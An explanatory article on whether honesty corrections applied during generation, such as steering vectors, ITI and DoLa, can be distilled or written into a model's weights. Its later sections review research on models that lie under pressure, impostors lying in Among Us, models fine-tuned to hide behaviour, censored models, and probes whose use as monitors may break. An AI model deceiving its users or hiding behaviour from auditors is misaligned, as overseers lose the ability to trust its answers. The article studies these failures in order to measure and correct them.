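# Whether inference-time honesty corrections survive distillation into model weights

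## What does it mean to correct a model's honesty during generation and then train the correction in?

A language model writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one. Its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, determine how likely each token is to come next. Language models often output fluent statements that are false. To reduce these errors, researchers can train the model further, which changes the weights, or they can leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates text. They can shift its internal computation, alter the token probabilities, or draw several answers and keep the best one. A change during generation that makes the answers more truthful or more candid is an *inference-time correction* ("inference" means running a trained model).

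The correction works only while someone applies it. To try to make the improvement last, researchers can use the corrected model's outputs as training targets, then remove the correction and test whether the model still answers better. Training one model, the *student*, on targets supplied by another, the *teacher*, is called *distillation*. In most work on corrections, the two start as the same model and the teacher's only advantage is the correction, which is called *self-distillation*.

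### Truthfulness, honesty and abstention

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and its internal state wrongly represents the answer as Sydney. If it outputs "Sydney", the answer is false but matches what the model represents, so it is honest but untruthful. If it outputs "Canberra", perhaps because of the prompt's wording, the answer is truthful but not honest. If it outputs "I don't know", it abstains, making no claim about the capital.

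Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote these distinctions down as implications that should hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but neither property is enough alone. *Representation Engineering* (2023) splits untruthful answers into capability failures, where the model faithfully expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where the output doesn't match what the model believes. Other sources use the terms differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, uses "truthful" to mean asserting only what the model believes, which is honesty in the scheme above. *A Survey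 on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions of honesty that range from not asserting what one doesn't believe to a broad sense that includes truthfulness and calibration.

The concept of "belief" is the weak point here. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt presses it to lie, provided that answer agrees with its answers to related questions. If the answers disagree, the benchmark records no belief. This is workable, but it infers belief from behaviour, and *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that several belief states can produce the same behaviour. Reading the model's internals might help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true.

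A model probably often has no settled belief to report. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates. The honest answer would have been "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer, including partial forms such as declining and then offering a guess.

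A model that declines every question can look truthful because it never states a falsehood, but it is useless. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the loss of good answers to excessive caution a "utility tax", and recommend tracking accuracy over all questions alongside accuracy over the questions the model attempts. They also argue for letting a model hedge its answer to reflect its actual uncertainty, instead of only answering flatly or declining. Scoring can also discourage abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test rewards guessing if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know".

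### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", ignoring all other tokens, the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

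A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from an activation. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements already labelled true or false, saves the activations at some layer, and fits a list of numbers θ so that

probability of "true" = sigmoid(θ · h),

where h is the activation and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the fit works on statements that the probe hasn't seen, then θ marks a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The fit by itself doesn't establish that the model uses that direction when it writes.

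A *steering vector* changes a model's activations. One common way to compute the vector, v, is to subtract the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. During generation the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the remaining layers use the shifted activation. In the running example the probabilities might move to 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney", while the weights stay the same. The standard example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which shifts activations along truth directions to close what it describes as a gap between "knowing" and "telling".

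### Why train a correction in?

Training a correction into a model takes compute once, while applying it during generation can add compute to every answer. Saving that compute is a weak reason to train in steering, which could just be left on if it works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) lists low overhead at test time among steering's attractions, and adding one vector per token takes almost no extra compute. Saving compute is a much better reason to train in other corrections. Drawing sixteen answers and keeping the best takes about sixteen times as much generation for every question, and a correction that compares two models at every token has to run both.

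A second reason concerns models whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. A steering vector or a custom sampling procedure is a separate piece of software, and whoever runs the model can leave it out, through carelessness as easily as on purpose. A correction inside the weights ships with them. (Someone who holds the weights can still train it away again.)

If the student has absorbed the correction, a developer can also correct the student's answers during generation and train again on the improved answers. This loop is known as expert iteration.

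When training moves the correction into the weights, the developer loses the ability to adjust its strength, α. Li and colleagues count this adjustability among the advantages of their method, since a cautious user can raise α and another user can lower it or set it to zero.

### The training methods

Five pieces of training vocabulary recur in this work.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) shows the model example answers and adjusts the weights so that each next token of the example becomes more probable.

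*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. It widens the gap between their probabilities, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the probability of the chosen answer often falls too, but by less than that of the rejected one. Training can therefore make a truthful answer less likely even when it is the chosen one.

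*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of example answers. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, scores each one, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average while lowering the probability of the rest.

*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) can make any of these updates while training far fewer values. The original weights stay frozen, and training fits two thin matrices whose product the model adds to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million.

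The *KL penalty* keeps training from dragging the model too far from where it began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) ),

with the sum running over every token v. In reinforcement learning the developer subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the model and its frozen starting copy from the reward, so that a high score bought with a large change in behaviour counts for less.

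The same divergence can serve as the whole training objective when a student learns from a teacher. If the steered teacher gives "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, and the student still gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18 with natural logarithms. Training pushes it towards zero. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns that "Sydney" should keep 0.3, which it can't learn from the teacher's text if that contains only the word "Canberra".

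### The procedure, step by step

1. Correct the model. Take a copy of the base model and apply the correction to it, for instance a steering vector at a fixed strength.
2. Collect what the corrected copy produces. This may be its finished answers, its next-token probabilities, or its activations at chosen layers.
3. Train the student on that material. The student normally starts from the base model's weights, and nobody steers it while it learns.
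4. Switch the correction off. The steering vector, probe or extra sampling goes away and the student runs alone.
5. Measure. Put the same questions, none of them from the training set, to the base model, the corrected model and the student.

Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) follow this order for mathematical reasoning and code in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*. They add a steering vector at every token to a frozen copy of the base model, the teacher, and train the student on the teacher's probabilities. The finished student runs without any intervention. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) describes a similar method, but the steered teacher is also given a reference solution. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call such help "privileged" because the student will not normally have it after release.

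In both of these methods, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities at each token. This is called *on-policy* training, and it is used because a student trained only on the teacher's answers gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes, which those answers don't contain.

If the student matched the corrected model's probabilities after every possible piece of text, the two would behave identically. But training covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the student matches the probabilities imperfectly even on those, so it is an open question how the student behaves on the rest.

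### What can survive

A simple number for the outcome is *retention*, the share of the correction's improvement that the student shows unaided:

retention = (student − base) / (corrected − base).

If the base model answers 40% of questions truthfully, the corrected model 60% and the student 55%, retention is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. Retention is 0 if training transferred none of the improvement, above 1 if the student is more truthful than the corrected model, and below 0 if the student is less truthful than the base model.

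The ratio is unstable when the correction had little effect. If the base model scores 40%, the corrected model 42% and the student 41%, retention is 0.5. On a test of a hundred questions, changing one of the student's answers could move that figure to 0 or 1.

Flaws in the underlying score also carry over to retention, and the main one to watch for is counting abstentions as truthful because they assert nothing false. Suppose the base model gives 40 true answers and 60 false ones. One correction turns 20 of the false answers into true ones, and another turns the same 20 into "I don't know". On a benchmark with this flaw, both corrected models score 60%. A student of either model that scores 55% has a retention of 0.75, even though one student has learned to give 15 more true answers and the other to decline 15 more questions.

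Even with a sound score, "the correction survived" can mean different things. In the narrowest sense, the behaviour survives on similar questions. For example, a student model trained on corrected answers about some countries' capitals now gets other countries' capitals right.

High retention on questions about capitals doesn't show whether the behaviour will also survive on new kinds of question, such as one about a medical myth or a prompt that offers the student a reason to lie. The student may have learned a general tendency to output what it represents as true, or only a habit tied to one format and subject.

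Training the correction in can also change what the internal signal means. Before training, a high probe reading correlated with true statements. Training changes the weights that produce the activations but not the probe, so the same reading on the updated model may no longer correlate with truth, even if every answer improves. That may not matter to someone who only wants right answers, but a developer who planned to keep using the probe as a monitor could no longer rely on it, and might not notice.

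A model's internal beliefs matter for honesty as well as for monitoring. Evans and colleagues warned that a system under pressure both to be honest and to state a falsehood can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Training on corrected answers may also change a student's output without changing its belief. A student that now outputs "Canberra" may have come to represent Canberra as Australia's capital, or it may give the same answer while still representing Sydney as the capital, having learned only which word to produce.

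## What do inference-time corrections change, and how well do they work?

How much a student model can gain depends first on how good the corrected model is. That differs between corrections that shift activations, change token probabilities or choose among samples.

### Shifting activations: inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues built inference-time intervention (ITI) around attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head outputs a short vector, and the layer adds a combination of these vectors to the activation. LLaMA-7B, the 2023 Meta model used in most of their experiments, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

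To find the heads that carry information about truth, they used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder. Pairing the questions with true and false answers gave 5,918 labelled examples. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on each question together with its answer, and save every head's output at the last token.
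2. Train a separate probe on each head's outputs, holding back a fifth of the examples to measure accuracy.
3. Select the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each selected head, subtract the average output over false answers from the average over true ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction θ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
5. During generation, replace each selected head's output x with x + ασθ, at every token.

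For LLaMA-7B they settled on K = 48 and α = 15, so each of 48 heads moves by fifteen standard deviations. That sounds violent, but pushes of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed the model's score. (Because the added vector is always the same, it can also go into the weights as a bias term.)

Li and colleagues based the gap between "knowing" and "telling" on two figures. The best single probe classified 83.3% of held-out examples correctly, while LLaMA-7B answered only about 30% of the questions truthfully when it had to write the answers itself. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing between two labels already scores about 50%, and the probe was trained on labelled examples that the model didn't have. The gap is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much the model "knows".

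In the best-known result, the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. That score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Alpaca's truthful share alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, so its informative share fell only slightly. The informative share fell further for Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA. Vicuna's truthful share rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the product rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, so the informative share must have dropped from about 93% to 84%. As α increases, the model replies "I have no comment" more often, and past some point the product falls again.

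In a 2023 comparison where every method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting example questions and answers in the prompt (few-shot prompting) raised it to 49.5%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 36.1%. On three other question sets, with directions and settings carried over from TruthfulQA, ITI raised multiple-choice accuracy by only 1.5 to 4.7 points, so a student model distilled from the corrected model would have little to learn on questions unlike those used to find the directions.

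### Why the most accurate probe direction steers badly

Step 4 could have used the probe's weight vector as the direction instead of the difference between averages. Li and colleagues tried both on LLaMA-7B. The weight vector raised the score from 30.5% to 34.8%, and the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%. They tuned α separately for each direction, so the gap doesn't come from a strength that happened to suit one of them.

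A toy example shows how the two directions can differ. Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is the statement's truth value (1 or 0) plus its length, and the second is the length alone. A true statement of length 5 gives (6, 5) and a false one gives (5, 5). A probe can classify perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But if true and false statements are equally long on average, their average outputs differ only in the first number, so the mean difference is (1, 0).

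Steering the false statement at (5, 5) one unit along the mean difference moves it to (6, 5), where a true statement of the same length would be. Steering it along the probe's direction until the probe gives the same output moves it to (5.5, 4.5) instead. The probe now classifies the statement as true, but the encoded length has also changed from 5 to 4.5. In a real head, the second coordinate could represent anything, and steering by many standard deviations would distort it badly.

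The geometry explains why the directions differ, but it can't show which of them the later layers respond to. Li and colleagues had to run the model to find out. They concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may well not be the one that causes the model to produce truthful text.

A classifier's direction and the mean difference don't always differ much. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that the two closely matched at every layer. They fitted their classifier to only 50 scenarios with a penalty on large weights. The penalty may explain the match, because a strong one pulls a classifier towards the mean difference.

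The mean difference does not always work either. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, argues that it finds directions that separate two kinds of text but do not necessarily control the output. Clark instead uses gradient descent to search for a change to the model that pushes its answers one way at positive strength and the opposite way at negative strength. On moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values, steering with the mean difference failed entirely. Clark's method scored 6.9 times as high as a simple prompt on Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, but on larger models its success varied much more with the random starting point.

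Another concern is that a direction estimated from a few examples could be mostly noise. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The task was to reduce toxicity, not falsehood, and the paper's version of ITI used the classifier's direction. ITI still worked reasonably well. On the harder of two prompt sets, it cut Gemma2-2B's toxic outputs from 13.4% to 7.2%, while the paper's own method, LinEAS, cut them to 4.0%. LinEAS trains the changes at all layers together, so the training accounts for how a change at one layer affects the next.

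Adding a mean-difference vector at every layer gave the most extreme results in that comparison. On one prompt set, DeepSeek-7B's toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 0.07%. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token, rose from 8.5 to more than 1,000, meaning the model no longer produced coherent language. Rodríguez and colleagues note that random sentences are not toxic. They are not lies either, so an honesty correction could appear to work for the same reason.

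So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model steered along its direction will work as a teacher for distillation. To judge that, a developer has to read and score the steered model's output.

### Changing the token probabilities: DoLa

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", adjusts the token probabilities and leaves the activations unchanged. A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into token probabilities, but applying the same conversion to an earlier layer gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *DoLa* that LLaMA-7B's early predictions settled by the middle layers for easy words such as "the" and "was", but were still changing near the last layer for names and dates. If factual knowledge comes in at the late layers, boosting the tokens whose probability rises in those layers should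 make the output more factual.

Let q_N(v) be the probability of token v at the final layer and q_M(v) its probability at an earlier layer M. DoLa scores each token by

F(v) = log( q_N(v) / q_M(v) ) if q_N(v) ≥ 0.1 × max q_N, and F(v) = −∞ otherwise,

and converts the scores back into probabilities, which amounts to dividing each surviving token's ratio by the sum of the ratios. The method picks M afresh at every token, as the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.

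Suppose the question is the capital of Washington State, and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.784 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Olympia | 0.215 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| Spokane | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 0 |

Seattle, the famous city, has the highest probability at both layers, but its probability falls from the earlier layer to the later one while Olympia's doubles, so DoLa ranks Olympia higher. The formula needs a cut-off because Spokane, with a ratio of 20, would otherwise win easily despite its tiny probability at both layers. The cut-off excludes Spokane because its later-layer probability of 0.02 is less than a tenth of Seattle's 0.55.

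DoLa adapts an older method, contrastive decoding, by comparing two layers of one model instead of a large model with a separate small one. On the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, contrastive decoding raised the share of truthful answers from 62.5% to 81.5%, but it also raised the share of questions the model declined from 38.1% to 62.7%. DoLa lowered the truthful share to 56.4% and the declined share to 8.2%. It raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, compared with 36.7% for contrastive decoding. Choosing a teacher by truthfulness alone would therefore favor contrastive decoding, even though the model then declines nearly two thirds of the questions.

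On LLaMA-7B, DoLa scored 40.8% and ITI 43.5%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Chuang and colleagues counted the DoLa answers that were both true and informative, and took ITI's score from Li and colleagues, who multiplied the average for truth by the average for informativeness. If most of ITI's uninformative answers were like "no comment", which counts as true, scoring ITI the way DoLa was scored would put it below DoLa.

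DoLa tends to make models repeat earlier sentences, which Chuang and colleagues suppressed with a penalty on repeated tokens. A developer can distil DoLa's text or probabilities into a student, but DoLa supplies no corrected activations to copy. Distilling the probabilities requires care because the cut-off sets many of them to exactly zero, and the divergence KL(student ‖ teacher) is infinite if the student gives any of those tokens a nonzero probability.

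### Choosing among samples

A developer can also sample n answers to a question, score each one for truthfulness, and keep the answer with the highest score. The score might come from a probe on the model's activations for that answer, or from asking the model whether the answer is true.

How much selecting among sampled answers helps depends on the scorer. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are true, and the scorer ranks a true answer above a false one 82% of the time. With two samples, both are true 9% of the time, only one is true 42% of the time, and neither is true 49% of the time. Selection then returns a true answer about 43% of the time (0.09 + 0.42 × 0.82). With a perfect scorer, it would do so 51% of the time.

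An accuracy of 82% is realistic, at least for telling statements apart in general. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarises research papers, reports this figure from a comparison of honesty techniques that Anthropic published in November 2025. The scorer in that comparison was the model itself, classifying its own statements. Ranking several answers to one question may be harder because they are more alike.

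Even a model trained to say false things can be usable for scoring answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers on these topics. But when asked to judge the same answers as if another model had written them, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. The experiment only tested whether the models could detect false answers, though a developer could also use their judgements to select among answers.

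Selecting from n samples can make an answer at most n times as likely, because an answer that the model gives with probability p appears among n samples with probability at most np. If the model gives the true answer once in a thousand samples, selecting from sixteen will return it at most 1.6% of the time. A larger n also makes it more likely that the samples include a false answer that the scorer rates too highly. However, selection needn't damage fluency the way a steering vector can, because the uncorrected model generates every answer.

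### Steering a model that has a reason to lie

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats misconceptions, but it gives the model no reason to lie. Ren and colleagues found that leading models with high scores on truthfulness benchmarks still often lied when a prompt pressured them to. More recent evaluations therefore put the model in situations where lying would serve a purpose.

The most favourable results for steering come from Herbster and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. Their training scenarios tell the model that it made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and then have the affected user ask about it. The system prompt has two versions, which end with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers fit a classifier to the model's activations from the two sets of answers, which gives them a direction for steering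 and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

They applied the direction in three ways. Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token. Target steering acts only on tokens on the dishonest side and moves them all to one point well inside the honest range. Mirror steering reflects those same tokens across the boundary. With the boundary at 0 and a strength of 1, a token at −3 moves to 3, and one at −0.1 moves only to 0.1.

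When a prompt told the model to deceive, steering raised its honesty score from about 23 to between 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale. The same model scored about 93 with an honest prompt, so steering closed between 56% and 77% of the gap.

The next table compares honesty on MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, with general quality, measured by how often a judge prefers the steered model's answers over the unsteered model's on ordinary instructions. The quality figures come from a companion post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

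| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty on MASK | Win rate against the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% (parity) |
| Uniform | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Target | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | about 42% |

The most honest steered version loses to the unsteered model on roughly ten out of eleven ordinary requests. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to where the boundary between honest and dishonest lies. On Llama, ordinary text falls close to the boundary or on the dishonest side, so target steering makes large changes to tokens that needed none, while mirror steering changes them only slightly. No setting here combines the highest honesty score with good performance on ordinary requests, and mirror steering looks like the better teacher for distillation even though its honesty score is lower.

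The same problem affects the result from Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors must lie to the other players, the crew, to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. An impostor can lose because it confesses or because it plays badly, and target steering damages general ability, so the 80% is better evidence of honesty than the 95%.

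Steering also helped with models whose dishonesty came from training. AuditBench consists of models fine-tuned to hide some behaviour, which an investigating AI agent tries to uncover. The agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases with the new steering tool, against 42% to 44% without steering. With the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool it succeeded in only 35% to 39%, slightly worse than with no tool, so the quality of the vector evidently matters a lot. On a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, target steering raised MASK honesty from 46.2% to 79.4%. It only partly repaired the rest of the model's behaviour, cutting misaligned responses from 40.7% to 24.2%.

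Steering has mostly done worse than prompting and fine-tuning in direct comparisons. Clark notes that in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, well-written prompts outperformed steering at getting a model to include a given concept in its text. Anthropic's November 2025 comparison used models with various forms of dishonesty. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Honesty steering vectors did worse than these simple methods.

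Casademunt and colleagues reached a similar ranking on the censored Qwen3 models. Few-shot prompting, fine-tuning on general honesty data, and sampling without the usual chat formatting increased truthful answers most reliably. Steering was less reliable, and no technique eliminated false answers. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat examples also made the models more honest, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Some of these techniques probably work by disrupting the models' tendency to conceal information rather than by encouraging honesty. A distilled student might therefore become more honest from the training itself, regardless of what the teacher's correction contributed.

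Herbster and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to poor contrast data and badly chosen layers. They cut the rate of dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% for steering in Anthropic's study. Their explanation is plausible, and the AuditBench result supports it, but a comparison across two studies can't isolate the cause. If fine-tuning on honest examples does as well as steering, a student trained on steered outputs also has to outperform a student trained directly on those examples.

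### What a student can inherit from an imperfect teacher

Li and colleagues print LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI, which show what a student model would copy. ITI introduces some errors. Asked to complete the name of a Gulf federation beginning with "United", the model originally answered the United Arab Emirates, but with ITI it answered the United States. Other errors are counted as improvements. One answer listed as newly true states that Salieri "was not a contemporary of Mozart", although the two composers worked in Vienna at the same time. A student trained on that answer would learn a falsehood.

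Hedging is also scored as improvement. On fifteen questions about confusable places, ITI changed three answers from false to true and two from true to false. None of the three "true" answers names the right place. One is "New", one is a remark about a different university, and one is "The answer is not known". The last may be honest for a small model, but a student trained on many such answers could learn to give them even for places it can identify.

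A loss of fluency is harder to see in single answers. ITI doubled Vicuna's perplexity on ordinary web text, from about 14 to 29. Herbster and colleagues found that in long conversations, uniform steering made Llama repeat itself more than either selective method did. With mirror steering, Llama repeated itself about as much as the unsteered honest model.

How much of this reaches the student depends on the training targets. A developer who trains on finished text can first discard answers that are repetitive, evasive or wrong, if there is a way to detect them. The teacher's probabilities are harder to filter, because a uniform steering vector shifts the distribution at every token, including tokens that needed no correction.

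## Can a correction be written into the weights without training, and does it last?

A developer can write some steering corrections into the weights without training a student model. If a correction always adds the same vector, or always rescales activations along one direction, the developer can calculate new weights that have the same effect and replace the old ones with them. Retention is then 1 from the start, apart from rounding, because the edited model does the same computation as the steered one. The edited model also keeps the steered model's flaws, such as repetition and needless hedging, because the developer has no intermediate step in which to filter them out.

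### Storing a constant shift

Many parts of a model multiply their input z by a matrix W, and some then add a fixed vector b, called the bias, to give the output Wz + b. Steering that adds a vector αv to this output gives Wz + b + αv. Replacing b with b + αv gives exactly the same result.

ITI fits this pattern. Once Li and colleagues have selected the heads and computed a direction for each, the shifts never change. The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix Q and adds up the results, so the shifts for all heads in a layer combine into a single vector:

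bias = α Σ Qσθ,

with the sum running over the selected heads. Shifting 48 heads therefore takes at most one stored vector in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers.

The project's code repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*, links to several Llama models with the shift already stored in their attention biases. Justin Ji, who prepared the 2024 versions, notes there that they don't match live ITI exactly, because the two edit activations at slightly different times. A bias acts on every token the model processes, including those in the user's question, which can affect the answer because the model computes each new token partly from the activations of earlier ones. Ji suggests applying the biases only to tokens after the prompt, to stay closer to the original method. But that requires custom software at run time, which storing the shift was meant to avoid.

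Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". That is true of weight matrices without biases. A matrix always turns an input of zero into an output of zero, so changing the matrix alone cannot add the same vector to every output. Llama models normally have no biases in their attention layers, so writing an offset into those layers requires adding biases, and the software that runs the models has to support them.

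### Storing an amplification

A matrix can store a different kind of steering, which rescales whatever the output already contains along a direction d. Let d have length 1. The number dᵀh then measures how far the output h extends along d, and amplifying that part by a factor a gives

h′ = h + a·d·(dᵀh).

Since h = Wz, the same change can go into the matrix:

W′ = W + a·d·dᵀ·W.

If d = (1, 0), a = 0.5 and the output is (2, 4), the output's component along d is 2. Adding half of that component gives a new output of (3, 4). A negative a shrinks the component along d, and a = −1 removes it, leaving (0, 4).

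Adding the constant vector (1, 0) would also have turned (2, 4) into (3, 4), but the two operations differ on other outputs:

| Original output | After adding (1, 0) | After amplifying with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−2, 4) | (−1, 4) | (−3, 4) |

Glass and colleagues point out that amplification can't induce a feature that is absent, which is the case in the second row. The case in the third row is worse for an honesty correction, because if positive values along d go with true statements and negative values with false ones, amplification pushes an output on the false side further in that direction.

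*WAQS* (2026) describes a steering method that combines a constant shift with one that depends on the activation. It writes both shifts into the weights, so steering adds no overhead during generation. On TruthfulQA, the method improved truthfulness and preserved fluency across several model families.

Other corrections have no such formula. Mirror steering, which did the least damage to Llama's general quality, acts only on tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. A matrix and a bias apply the same calculation to every token, so they can't store that condition. DoLa compares two layers' predictions at every token, and choosing among samples requires generating several complete answers. To put these corrections into the weights, a developer has to train the model on either the corrected outputs or the corrected activations. A method called CASAL does the latter for steering.

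### Giving each component its own edit

Amplifying a truth direction throughout a model would strengthen the components that push towards falsehood as well as those that push towards truth. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each component its own strength, which can be negative. The components are single attention heads and single neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

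They first compute a mean-difference steering vector for each layer from truthful and untruthful answers. Each component then receives the edit

ΔW = λ·d·kᵀ,

where d is the steering vector and k is Wᵀd, both scaled to length 1. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, so this is a rank-one edit. It is also the amplification formula again, with a equal to λ divided by the length of Wᵀd.

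The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's average output. A positive g means that the component pushes towards truthful answers on average, and a negative g that it pushes the other way. The rule is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / s,

where the threshold t and the scale s come from a search over settings. With t = s = 0.06, a component with g = 0.15 gets a strength of 1.5, one with g = −0.09 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.04 gets no edit at all. For truthfulness, most of the edits that mattered were to a small number of attention heads. On Gemma-2-2B they were mainly negative, so the gains there probably came from weakening heads that favoured false answers.

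The truthfulness test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. The edit raised Llama-3-8B's score on TruthfulQA from 40.3% to 53.1%, where random guessing between two answers would score 50%. Its score on another benchmark, Expert-FACTOR, rose from 41.5% to 54.2%. The test doesn't measure whether the edited model writes more truthful answers of its own. Average accuracy on mathematics, coding and commonsense questions fell from 65.8% to 62.7%, with mathematics falling most.

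A high TruthfulQA score can be misleading. When Sun and colleagues removed the threshold and edited every component, Llama-3-8B scored 58.0% on TruthfulQA, the highest of any variant they tried on that model, but 0% on all three tests of general ability.

The result also depends on which model labels the answers used to compute the steering vectors. Sun and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the judge, then repeated the process with Claude Opus 4.6, whose labels matched QwQ-32B's on 83.8% of 408 answers. Claude's labels produced a smaller gain on TruthfulQA, to 50.6%, but no loss in general ability (66.3%). Most of the improvement therefore remained when the judge changed, and the loss in ability seems avoidable.

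Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the truthful answers they had used to compute the vectors. Training all the weights improved truthfulness modestly and usually damaged other abilities, while training a rank-one adapter had almost no effect. The edit did better than either, but a few hundred answers is very little data for fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence about distillation on a larger scale.

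### How closely can a weight change imitate steering?

*Steer2Edit* uses a steering vector as a guide to which weights to edit, and doesn't try to reproduce the steered model. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask when a change to the weights and a shift in the activations have the same effect. Their simplest case is an MLP that computes

y = W₂ φ(W₁h),

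where φ is a curved function applied to each number separately. A small shift Δh in the input changes the output by approximately

W₂ D W₁ Δh,

where D holds the slopes of φ at the current values. Small changes to the two matrices change the output by approximately

W₂ D ΔW₁ h + ΔW₂ φ(W₁h).

The first part of this expression equals the effect of steering whenever ΔW₁h = W₁Δh. Some ΔW₁ satisfies this condition for any single nonzero activation h, but finding one that works for every activation is harder. A constant shift poses the same problem as before, because a matrix can't add a fixed vector to every output. A shift before the MLP has no term matching the second part, which comes from changing W₂, but a shift after the MLP can provide one.

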